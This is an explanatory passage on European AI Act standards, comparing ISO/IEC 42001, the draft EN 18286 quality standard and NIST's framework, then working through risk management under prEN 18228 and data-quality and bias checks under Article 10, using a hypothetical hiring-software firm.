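That criticism is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires a firm to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. But the firm still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

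### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard

ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals from the quality management system that Article 17 requires, as the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* confirms. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the newsletter writer adamleonsmith reports that the Commission's AI Office had already reached a similar view in May 2024.

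A more specific reason in the same newsletter is that choosing controls from a list counts as an arbitrary choice, which a harmonised standard may not allow. This rule follows from the presumption of conformity. If a firm could leave out the controls on data and still conform to a cited standard, authorities would have to presume that it met a legal duty on data even though it had done nothing to meet it.

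Some of the Act's duties are also missing from the international standards. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compare Article 17 with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. They find that neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents under it, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about incidents, but this is different from the legal duty to report them to an authority.

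A new standard was probably a cleaner solution than adapting ISO/IEC 42001, which would have needed many additions. CEN and CENELEC can adapt international standards as well as adopt them, so they could perhaps have made the Annex A controls compulsory and added the missing duties, and firms would not have needed a second standard. However, the adapted text would still have been about the organisation as a whole, while Article 17 requires a provider to ensure that its high-risk systems comply with the law.

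A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high on leadership, planning, staff, documents and internal review, and as weakest on controls for individual products. This is their own assessment, and they work for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells certification and training. Most high-risk systems qualify for self-assessment, as adamleonsmith notes, although Naderi and colleagues state in their slides that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

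### What EN 18286 means by quality

ISO 9000, the vocabulary for ISO 9001, defines quality as the degree to which something's characteristics fulfil requirements, including those of customers. EN 18286 adapts this definition: it removes the reference to degree and limits the requirements to regulatory ones. Quality in EN 18286 therefore means compliance with the AI Act, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

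For the hiring firm, this changes who can find fault with the software. A client's satisfaction with shortlists that arrive in an hour is part of quality under ISO 9001, but under EN 18286 it does not make up for software that breaks the law. The draft also defines a complaint to include any statement, by anyone, that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm, so a rejected applicant who has never bought anything from the firm can make one.

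Naderi and colleagues conclude that the affected person becomes part of how quality is judged. That is true only as far as the law protects the person. An applicant whom the software treats badly but legally is no better off under EN 18286 than under ISO 9001, and perhaps worse off, because ISO 9001 leaves room for expectations that go beyond the law.

The definition also limits the standard's use outside the high-risk category. A provider of a tool that only schedules interviews has no duties under Article 17, so a certificate of "quality" would provide almost no information about its tool. Naderi and colleagues judged that, for such a provider, an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the standard's clauses and another 37% after reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% would lose their content. They still see value in the standard's working methods if the firm declares which requirements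 it measures itself against.

### EN 18286 clause by clause

Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must include. The table matches them by subject with clauses of the October 2025 draft. Clause numbers may differ in the published edition.

| Article 17 requires | Draft clauses | What the hiring firm could show |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment and changes to the system | 4.2 to 4.4, 9.3 | A list of its legal duties, with the method chosen for each |
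| Procedures for design and its verification | 8.3, 8.4 | Written requirements for the ranking and reviews of the design |
| Procedures for development and quality control | 8.3, 8.4 | Approvals for each version |
| Tests before, during and after development, and how often they take place | 8.4 | A test plan and all its results |
| The standards and other specifications it applies | 4.4.3, Annex B | A reason for each choice |
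| Data management | 8.5 | The origin and handling of past applications |
| The risk management system | 8.1 | Its analysis of risks to applicants |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Reports from clients and what it did about them |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | A procedure with a named person in charge |
| Communication with authorities, clients and others | 7.3 | A contact point and a record of correspondence |
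| Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | Dated documents for every version |
| Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | A plan in case the supplier of its language model withdraws it |
| The responsibilities of management and staff | 5.1 to 5.3 | A list of who decides what |

A few clauses, such as 8.6 on environmental sustainability, have no direct counterpart in that list. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 cover management and closely resemble ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 8 and 9 follow a product from conception to retirement. Naderi and colleagues compare these two clauses with ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

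Clause 4 requires the firm to decide which AI systems its quality management system covers. It then identifies every legal requirement that applies to them and writes a strategy for meeting each one. For the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, clause 4.4.3 of the draft allows four approaches, alone or in combination:

- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications
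- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including the firm's own

Here the firm chooses only the method, which is a narrower freedom than the one that disqualified ISO/IEC 42001. It can decide how to measure accuracy, but not whether the accuracy requirement applies. Nothing has been cited or adopted for Articles 9 to 15, so for now the firm has to use other standards or its own solutions.

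Clause 8 uses the terms verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. Validation also means confirming that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If the specification requires the software to rank applicants as past recruiters did, the firm can verify that it does so in 95% of cases. To validate the software, the firm would also have to ask whether those recruiters chose fairly, because software that copied their prejudices could still pass verification.

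A note in the draft suggests ways to verify that the firm has dealt with risks to fundamental rights. They include consulting people who may be affected or organisations that represent them, testing under real conditions and asking independent experts for a review. Annex A describes such consultation in more detail. But the note is worded as what verification "can" include, and the annex is informative, so neither obliges the firm to consult job applicants.

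Clause 9 covers the period after release. The draft copies the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to health. If the hiring firm discovers that its software has been discriminating unlawfully against group B, it may have to report a serious incident, even if nothing has crashed and no client has complained.

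The Act lets a firm scale its quality management system to its size, as long as the system remains rigorous enough for compliance. adamleonsmith reports that the draft has no separate requirements for small firms, although the drafters tried to avoid demands that small firms could not meet. According to the Future of Life Institute, the July 2026 amendment also simplified documentation duties for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms. However, a firm's size is a poor guide to the risk its software poses, since a firm with five employees can rank a million applicants.

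### What EN 18286 leaves to other standards

EN 18286 gives a provider a structure for organising its compliance, but most of the technical methods are elsewhere. Naderi and colleagues state that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity, and that it does not replace sector-specific quality standards. A medical device maker can add the requirements of EN 18286 to an existing ISO 13485 system instead of running two systems.

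The gap matters most for risk management. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system of Article 9, but the detailed method for risk management is in prEN 18228. The hiring firm can meet clause 8.1 with its own method, but it cannot rely on EN 18286 to show that the method satisfies Article 9.

The October 2025 draft weakens providers' case for waiting for the missing standards. Clause 4.4.2 describes the essential requirements as written to support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards".

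### NIST's voluntary framework

In the United States, the usual starting point is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which adapts version 1.0 of the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The four functions would apply to the hiring firm as follows:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers, and supports the other three functions. The hiring firm would decide who can stop a release.
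- Map establishes the context. The firm would describe what the software is for, who uses it and whom it could harm.
- Measure covers the choice of metrics and the tests. The firm would compare errors between groups and record what it could not measure.
- Manage sets priorities and responses. The firm would decide which risks to reduce first, and when to withdraw the software.

Each function is divided into categories and subcategories. The 72 subcategories describe outcomes, such as having documented roles, without prescribing a method or threshold, and an organisation can use as many or as few as it likes. ISO points out that certification is possible only against a document that contains requirements. NIST's framework contains none, so a firm that says it follows the framework may have done a great deal or very little.

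A law can give a voluntary framework legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

NIST can revise its framework without a vote of national standards bodies, which makes the framework quicker to update and easier for a government to redirect. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in the Govern function, in a category on the make-up of the teams that manage AI risks.

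| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risks count | The organisation's, informed by an assessment of effects on people | Those of the people whom the AI Act protects | Those of people, organisations and ecosystems |
| What it controls | The organisation's management of AI | A defined set of AI systems, over their whole life | Whatever the organisation selects |
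| What a firm may leave out | Annex A controls, with reasons | No legal requirement that applies to it | Anything |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity, as far as Annex ZA allows | No presumption of conformity |
| Certification | Possible | Possible, but the presumption does not depend on it | Not possible |

A company that sells hiring software only in the United States might sensibly start with NIST's framework, which is free, and add ISO/IEC 42001 when clients ask for a certificate. If the company also sold in the EU, neither would replace the work needed to comply with Article 17.

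### Do these systems change what firms do?

Large AI companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. These announcements show that customers value certificates, or that the companies expect them to, but not that certification made either company's systems safer. It is too early to expect evidence of EN 18286's effects, because the duties it supports do not apply yet.

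Research on older management standards gives some idea of what to expect. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study is good evidence that adoption is associated with business success, but it did not measure whether the companies' products improved. Better-run companies may also be more likely to adopt the standard, and matching can only partly correct for this.

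Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved compliance with government regulations. This finding is relevant to the AI Act because it concerns legal duties that protect outsiders, as Article 17 does. But it may not carry over to AI, because inspectors already knew how to measure pollution and the facilities knew that inspectors might come. Nobody has yet enforced the AI Act's high-risk duties.

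Critics object that certifying a management system only certifies paperwork. Their best example is the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or visit unannounced, although it must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply.

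Most providers of high-risk AI will not receive such visits, because they can assess themselves. The hiring firm could write all the procedures that EN 18286 requires, declare that it follows them and never meet an outside auditor unless a client or an authority decided to check.

Defenders reply that no one can trust a product test without knowing how the firm ran it. Suppose the hiring firm's software is unfair, but the test sample is so small that the software has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A team that repeats the test on twenty fresh samples has a 64% chance of at least one pass. If it reports only that pass, a client sees a valid test with a good result. Requiring staff to record every run, and auditing those records, would reveal the other nineteen runs.

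This reply is convincing for firms that are careless or under pressure. In most such firms nobody sets out to cheat, but someone reruns a test before a deadline and the first result gets lost. The reply is much weaker for a firm that intends to deceive, because the people who would hide a test result can also falsify the log. Poly Implant Prothèse, for example, kept its quality system documents in good order. To detect this kind of deception, an inspector needs a check the firm does not control, such as an unannounced visit or a new test on data the firm has never seen.

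## Managing risk over a system's life

EN 18286 requires a provider to have a risk management system but leaves the method to another standard. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat this work throughout the system's life, using what it learns from monitoring the system in use. The residual risk, which remains after those measures, must be acceptable, but Article 9 does not define how much risk is acceptable.

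The draft standard prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, May 2026) sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. The provider writes a plan, then carries out risk analysis, evaluation, testing and control. It keeps the records in a risk management file, so an inspector can later see what the provider knew when it released the software.

### From hazard to harm

The analysis starts with the system's intended purpose. Under the Act's definition, which the draft adopts, this includes what the provider promises in sales material. If the hiring firm promises in its brochure that the software will reject unsuitable candidates, automatic rejection is part of the intended purpose, even if the firm tells recruiters in the manual to check every decision.

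The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be unintentional according to the draft. For example, a recruiter with 300 applications and one free afternoon may read only the top twenty, even if the instructions require more.

A system's risks also depend on its characteristics, such as autonomy, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as the division between actions that need a person and actions the system carries out alone. The same model might sort a list of applicants for a recruiter or send out rejections overnight, but the rejections are riskier because nobody can catch a mistake before it reaches the applicant.

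The provider then looks for hazards. The draft takes several of its terms from medical device safety standards, where harm is injury or damage, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. The draft also uses the term "risk scenario", which is roughly the chain of events that leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation.

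In the hiring example, the hazard could be that the model has learned to mark down applicants with career breaks. A qualified nurse who spent three years caring for a parent applies, and the software ranks the application 412th. The hazardous situation arises when recruiters rely on the ranking and read only the first 300 applications. The harm is that the nurse loses the chance of a job. Separating these steps helps the firm see where it could intervene. It could retrain the model or have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications.

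A law that protects rights needs a broader definition of harm than injury and damage. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024), a collection of cases for people drafting the standards, defines harm as interference with a fundamental right. In one case, a personality assessment from the Finnish company Digital Minds let employers scan applicants' private emails and social media posts without consent. This would have interfered with the applicants' privacy even if the assessment had been perfectly accurate, so a firm that counts only wrong rejections would miss the harm.

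### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its clauses on management responsibilities include a policy for setting the criteria.

An annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Data can show how many qualified people the software rejects, but deciding how many is too many takes judgement. The firm can inform that judgement with evidence, such as how often recruiters make the same mistake without the software, or what organisations that represent applicants consider tolerable. "Objective" can therefore mean only that the criteria are precise enough for two auditors to reach the same result,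 and that the firm has given reasons for them.

Leaving the level open makes sense because the same standard has to cover hiring, exam marking and border control, and no single figure would suit all of them. It would also be odd for a private committee to decide how many people may wrongly lose the chance of a job.

However, the draft leaves that decision to a company that earns money from selling the software. One provider could choose a limit of 3% and a competitor 10%, and both could conform. The draft's treatment of acceptable risk supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 prediction that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise.

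Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw want the Commission to oversee politically contested standards and issue them as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. A more modest remedy would be to require providers to publish their limits and the reasons for them, so that clients and applicants could compare products.

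The Commission will face this question when it reviews the finished standard. One objection to ISO/IEC 42001 was that firms arbitrarily choose their own controls from a list. Letting firms choose their own limit seems at least as arbitrary, unless the standard sets strict requirements for justifying it.

### The 120 applicants

Suppose the client receives applications from 2,000 qualified people a year, and the firm's tests show that the software wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants. That would be 120 people a year at this client. The firm had set a limit of 3%, or 60 people, so it has to reduce the risk.

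Article 9 ranks risk controls by preference. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures against the risks it cannot eliminate and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The draft also ranks risk controls. Design comes first because an improvement to the model works even if a tired recruiter doesn't read a warning.

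Suppose the firm tries other training data and a better CV reader, and neither helps. It then changes the software to send borderline cases to a recruiter. In a trial, this human review rescues 80 of the 120 people. The remaining 40 are 2% of qualified applicants, which is below the limit.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2,000 qualified applicants | The client's records and somebody's definition of "qualified" |
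| 6% wrongly rejected (120 people) | The firm's tests |
| Limit of 3% (60 people) | The firm's own acceptability criteria |
| 2% after human review (40 people) | The firm's trial of the control |

The draft doesn't provide any of these numbers. The firm has to justify the 3%, and its top management is accountable for the policy behind it. A measurement showing that recruiters without the software wrongly reject 5% would be a relevant reason. The product's ability to achieve 3% would not be relevant, because it doesn't determine whether applicants should have to accept that rate.

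Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Without this rule, the firm could have seen the 6% and then set its limit at 7%.

Getting below the limit may not be enough. If a simple design change would spare another 20 people, the words "as far as technically feasible" suggest that the firm must make it. It is unclear how far this duty extends, since a provider can improve almost any model by spending enough money.

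The firm also has to judge the overall residual risk. Suppose it treats career breaks, foreign qualifications and unusual CV layouts as three separate hazards, and each makes the software reject a different 2% of qualified applicants. Each hazard is within the 3% limit, but together they bring the rate back to 6%. A firm could meet every limit by dividing one large risk into several small ones, so the overall criterion matters as much as the individual limits.

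### When the control fails in use

The 2% rate depends on the client's recruiters. If they skip half of the borderline cases, they will rescue about 40 people instead of 80. The software and its users will then wrongly reject 80 people, or 4%, which is above the limit again even though nobody has changed the model.

Under the draft, the provider therefore collects information before and after release, reviews it and decides what to do. The firm could ask clients to have a recruiter read a random sample of rejected applications every quarter. Waiting for complaints would not work well, because few rejected applicants know that they were qualified or that software ranked them. If clients are skipping reviews, the firm could redesign the software so that it cannot issue a borderline rejection until someone has opened the application.

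New information can also affect the limit itself, and the draft has a process for updating acceptability criteria. Providers must take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research. If competing products routinely reach 1%, a 3% limit becomes hard to defend.

### Risk to the organisation

Many firms already manage risk under ISO 31000, a guideline for organisations of every kind. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. The European draft is instead based on product safety and explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. It covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where the damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

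The hiring firm could reach opposite decisions under the two approaches. Suppose each of the 120 wrongly rejected people has a 0.5% chance of suing successfully, and each successful suit would cost the firm €20,000. The expected loss is €12,000 a year. If human review would cost €30,000, a manager who considers only the firm's finances would reject the review. The firm might buy insurance instead, which ISO 31000 accepts as a way to share risk. But insurance does not help the applicants, so it would not count as a control under Article 9.

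Under ISO 31000, each organisation decides how far its objectives take account of people outside it. Many would include fair treatment of applicants.

Firms can still use much of the older material. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards as the basis for checking compliance with Article 9 until prEN 18228 is ready. This is sensible for techniques such as workshops to find hazards, but the firm has to replace the criteria it uses to judge the results, because Article 9 is about harm to other people. Whether a system is high-risk depends only on the Act, not on these standards.

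### Can harm to rights be a number?

The draft follows the Act in treating risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act does not explain how to combine the two, but engineers often multiply them. If P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity, the expected risk is the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all events. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines whether this works for fundamental rights and finds that probability, severity and their combination can each be interpreted in several ways.

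Probability depends on what counts as an event. The software's 120 wrong rejections are 6% of qualified applicants but only 1.2% of the client's 10,000 applications. The probability that it wrongly rejects at least one person in a year is close to 100%. If the firm had applied its 3% limit to all applications, the original software would have passed without any human review.

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the interpretation that suits the provider. They also warn that a provider who estimates probability only from observed cases has a reason to collect little data, because a harm nobody has recorded then gets a probability of zero. This is a danger in hiring, where most wrong rejections go unrecorded. As a remedy, they suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. An inspector would then see the 6%, the 1.2% and the near certainty side by side.

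Severity is hard to measure because it has no natural unit. Courts sometimes put a price on an interference with rights, as in *Bindl v Commission*, where an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But money is a poor measure of lost freedom of expression, and the Commission's own impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

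Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose ranking harms by severity, for instance on a scale from low to very high. This is a reasonable way to compare harms, but it does not justify multiplying severity by probability. Suppose the firm rates both on four-point scales. It gives wrong rejections a severity of 2 and a probability of 4, and leaks of applicants' health data a severity of 4 and a probability of 1. The products are 8 and 4, so wrong rejections look like the greater risk. If the firm instead numbers the same four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 10, the products are 8 and 10, and leaks look like the greater risk, even though the harms and their probabilities are the same.

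A better approach is to consider severity first and probability second. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act already works this way. For example, it bans police, with some exceptions, from using biometric data to identify people in public places in real time. The ban is based on how severe the interference is, regardless of how probable harm is in each case.

MacLaren and colleagues describe a case that shows the advantage of starting with severity. Software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women over 55 or men over 60. If 10,000 people had applied, about 2% would have been wrongly rejected, and a firm with a 3% limit on wrong rejections might have accepted that rate. An assessor who started with severity would have told the company to remove the age rule, however few people it affected.

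Some critics object to any scoring of rights. Gasiola and colleagues report that legal scholars have described rights as moral boundaries on what companies and public bodies may do, and have questioned whether anyone can measure the value of a right. On this view, a firm cannot excuse a violation by showing that it is rare. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* finds that extending product-safety methods to fundamental rights raises difficult questions. But a ban on all residual risk would rule out every hiring tool and every human recruiter. Even MacLaren and colleagues, who want much stronger protection, accept that providers cannot eliminate these risks.

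A percentage limit on errors seems defensible when a system judges everyone by lawful criteria. But meeting the limit does not show that the criteria are lawful, and an average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group.

The draft deals with fundamental rights separately in its Annex C. According to the contents list in *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the edition from DIN, Germany's national standards body, the annex covers who is legally obliged to respect rights, how far each right extends, and how to judge the extent of an interference when setting acceptability criteria. These are the right questions, but the annex is informative, so it sets no requirements.

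*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes that, after estimating likelihood and severity, the assessor also apply a legal balancing test, much as a court weighs competing rights and interests. Gasiola and colleagues also favour balancing, and they include the costs that regulation imposes on providers. Counting those costs is easier to accept when lawmakers decide which systems to regulate than when a provider judges its own product, because the provider would be weighing its own expenses against other people's rights.

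### Impact assessments by deployers

Article 9 applies to providers, who may know little about the places where clients will use their software. Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the hiring software would have to carry out the assessment, but the hypothetical client would not, because it is an ordinary private employer.

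The council would describe how it will use the software, how often and on whom. It would list the risks to those people and explain how humans will oversee the system, what it will do if something goes wrong, and how people can complain. It would report the results to the authority that supervises the market.

Methods for assessing AI's effects on rights are still developing. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, finds that only a few models go beyond raising awareness and include some quantification. Mantelero recommends repeating the assessment after the first measures to reduce risk, depending on how much risk remains and whether it is acceptable.

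Mantelero also criticises a rule in Article 7 that bars the Commission from treating harm to rights as easily reversible when it considers adding uses to the high-risk list. Some harm to rights is reversible. If a recruiter finds a wrongly rejected application before the council fills the job, the applicant has lost very little, but a month later the job may be gone. A deployer can therefore make errors less severe by scheduling checks early.

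Practical help has started to appear. A guide that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025 recommends involving the people a system may affect and publishing information about the assessment, according to ETUC. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) has warned that AI can profoundly affect rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum. Its report draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in fields that include employment. JTC 21 also plans two informative Technical Reports, one on impact assessment and one containing a checklist for AI risks, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

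### Forty sources of risk in the Act's text

A provider starting its risk analysis needs some idea of what can go wrong with AI. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues published a list of risk sources taken from the Act itself in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (September 2026). They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, and four raters classified each by whether it mainly addressed an AI-specific source of risk, a process or a document.

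Of the 87 requirements, only 27 (31%) mainly addressed an AI-specific source of risk. Another 40 concerned processes, including all 18 in Article 9, and 20 concerned documents. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers deliberately left providers to identify most risks.

They derived 40 sources of risk from the wording of the articles, in three groups: data, the interaction between people and AI, and technical faults and attacks. Those that could affect the hiring firm include unrepresentative data, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and feedback loops that reinforce bias. The firm could record which of the 40 apply to its software.

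It also had to consider other risks, because Article 9 covers every foreseeable risk. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly mention distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system processes in use start to differ from its training data. This could easily happen to the hiring software, for example when a new professional qualification replaces an old one and the model does not recognise it.

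The classification is less certain than the exact counts suggest. All four raters were AI specialists from the same institution, and lawyers might have classified some requirements differently. The raters' agreement was substantial overall, with a kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but it was lowest, at 0.61, for the category from which the list comes. The list is still a useful starting point for a provider's own analysis because each entry refers to a specific provision of the Act.

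### The enquiry and the withdrawn German edition

JTC 21 finished an earlier version of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, while a revised scope was awaiting approval. In February, ETUC described the draft as explicitly considering vulnerable people and effects on markets and society. The scope published in May mentions neither. Article 9 still requires providers to consider vulnerable groups.

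The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft. The Swedish standards body SIS (2026) set a comment deadline of 1 July, and its Finnish counterpart SFS (2026) set one of 9 July. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the vote's result or the number of comments. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so we cannot assume that this draft passed.

In Germany, DIN lists an English-language edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft, dated June 2026, as withdrawn. It gives no reason, but a new edition in German and English has probably just replaced it. DIN published the new edition on 11 September, with comments open until 11 November. It lists both editions under the same continuing project and does not mark the European draft itself as withdrawn.

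The German standards body DIN accepted comments on its bilingual draft of EN 18286 until 20 April 2026, almost three months after the European enquiry on the standard had closed, but this late deadline is not a sign of trouble.

A reference in prEN 18228 still needs correcting. The draft makes only one other document part of its requirements, prEN 18229-1, which it describes as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed these subjects as three separate drafts. Unless the experts update the reference, a provider whose main control is human review would be sent to a standard on logging.

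The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's planned publication date. The duties for hiring software begin about eight months later, on 2 December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review and cite the standard in that time. The invented firm would be unwise to wait, because the standard will not set an acceptable error rate. It can start collecting evidence for its 3% limit now.

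## Checking data quality and bias

In tests, the hiring firm's software wrongly rejected 6% of qualified applicants. That figure could mislead the client if its applicants differ from the people in the test data, or if the errors fall mostly on one group. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses both problems with rules on the data that providers use to build and test high-risk systems.

### What Article 10 requires

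The amended *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the provider intends the system to be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. For example, a firm that trained its software on job applications to Dutch banks would struggle to justify selling it to Portuguese hospitals. If a system does not learn from data, only its testing data have to meet these criteria.

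A provider can satisfy the criteria with a combination of data sets. If one client's past applications include few people over 55, another client's may fill the gap. Article 10 also lists the practices that a provider's data governance must cover:

| Practice | What the hiring firm could do |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Decide whether to predict who can do the job or whom past recruiters chose |
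| Collection and origin | Record which clients supplied applications and why applicants originally gave their data |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Write rules for labelling an applicant "qualified" |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | State whether a career break counts as evidence of anything |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Check that each group is large enough to test |
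| Examination for possible bias | Compare labels and errors between groups |
| Measures against bias | Correct labels or collect more applications |
| Gaps that prevent compliance | Note that nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed |

The assumptions deserve the most attention because no database directly records whether someone is qualified. The firm has only signs of it, such as a recruiter's decision or a later performance review. Article 10 also emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. If the firm retrains its model each year on the people the model shortlisted, the retraining can reinforce an early mistake about group B.

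### Measuring the quality of a data set

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the European draft on these subjects, prEN 18284, contains requirements for design choices, collection and preparation, and metrics for four characteristics: representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The hiring firm could measure representativeness by comparing the mix of people in its data with the mix among the client's applicants. It could assess relevance by asking whether each field has any bearing on the job. It could estimate correctness by having a second person relabel a sample of applications.

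*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives the draft's clauses as of June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group writing the draft. The clauses cover a data set from planning, through raw data and annotations, to release, maintenance and retirement. One clause calls for the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test records must differ in substance from training records. For example, if the same person applied to two clients with nearly the same CV, putting one copy in the training set and the other in the test set would make the software look better than it is.

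A provider who wants a finished standard can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 2 covers data quality measures for 23 characteristics, including completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness. CEN-CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European standard in May 2025, although adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025) contains requirements for managing data quality, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) describes a process for achieving it.

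Completeness is the easiest characteristic to put into a formula. A simple version is

C = 1 − m/n

where n is the number of values that should be present and m is the number missing. Suppose the firm has 50,000 past applications, and 2,500 of them lack the applicant's years of experience. Completeness for that field is 1 − 2,500/50,000, or 95%, which sounds good.

But suppose 600 of the gaps are among 30,000 applications from group A and 1,900 are among 20,000 from group B. Completeness is then 98% for group A and 90.5% for group B. If the firm deletes every incomplete record, group B's share of the data falls from 40% to about 38%. The people removed may also have something in common, such as careers that do not fit the form.

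Even counting missing values requires deciding which empty fields qualify. The final draft of the second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) normally counts an empty text field as a missing value, but not in some applications. A blank under "career breaks" may mean that the applicant had none or skipped the question.

### Finding and reducing bias

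ISO/IEC TS 12791, a Technical Specification for systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, gives the most detailed published instructions on bias. The work it describes starts before anyone trains a model (ISO/IEC, 2024). An organisation identifies the people whom unwanted bias could harm, including people who belong to more than one group, such as women over 55. It also documents the conditions in which it will evaluate the system and examines each data source for bias.

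The organisation also sets its acceptance criteria before the evaluation. The criteria must be testable, and numerical if they concern the system's outputs. If the system is correct less often for one group, the organisation has to tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It may not have to remove it, because it chooses the tolerances itself, much as a provider chooses its own limit for acceptable risk.

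During design, the organisation looks for features that stand in for group membership, such as a postcode that may reveal ethnic origin. It should also check the labels, for instance by having several people label the same applications and measuring how often they agree.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) sets out the testing steps. In static testing, the tester examines the data without running the system, and has to check whether missing values are evenly spread across the groups at risk. This check would reveal the uneven gaps in the hiring firm's work experience data.

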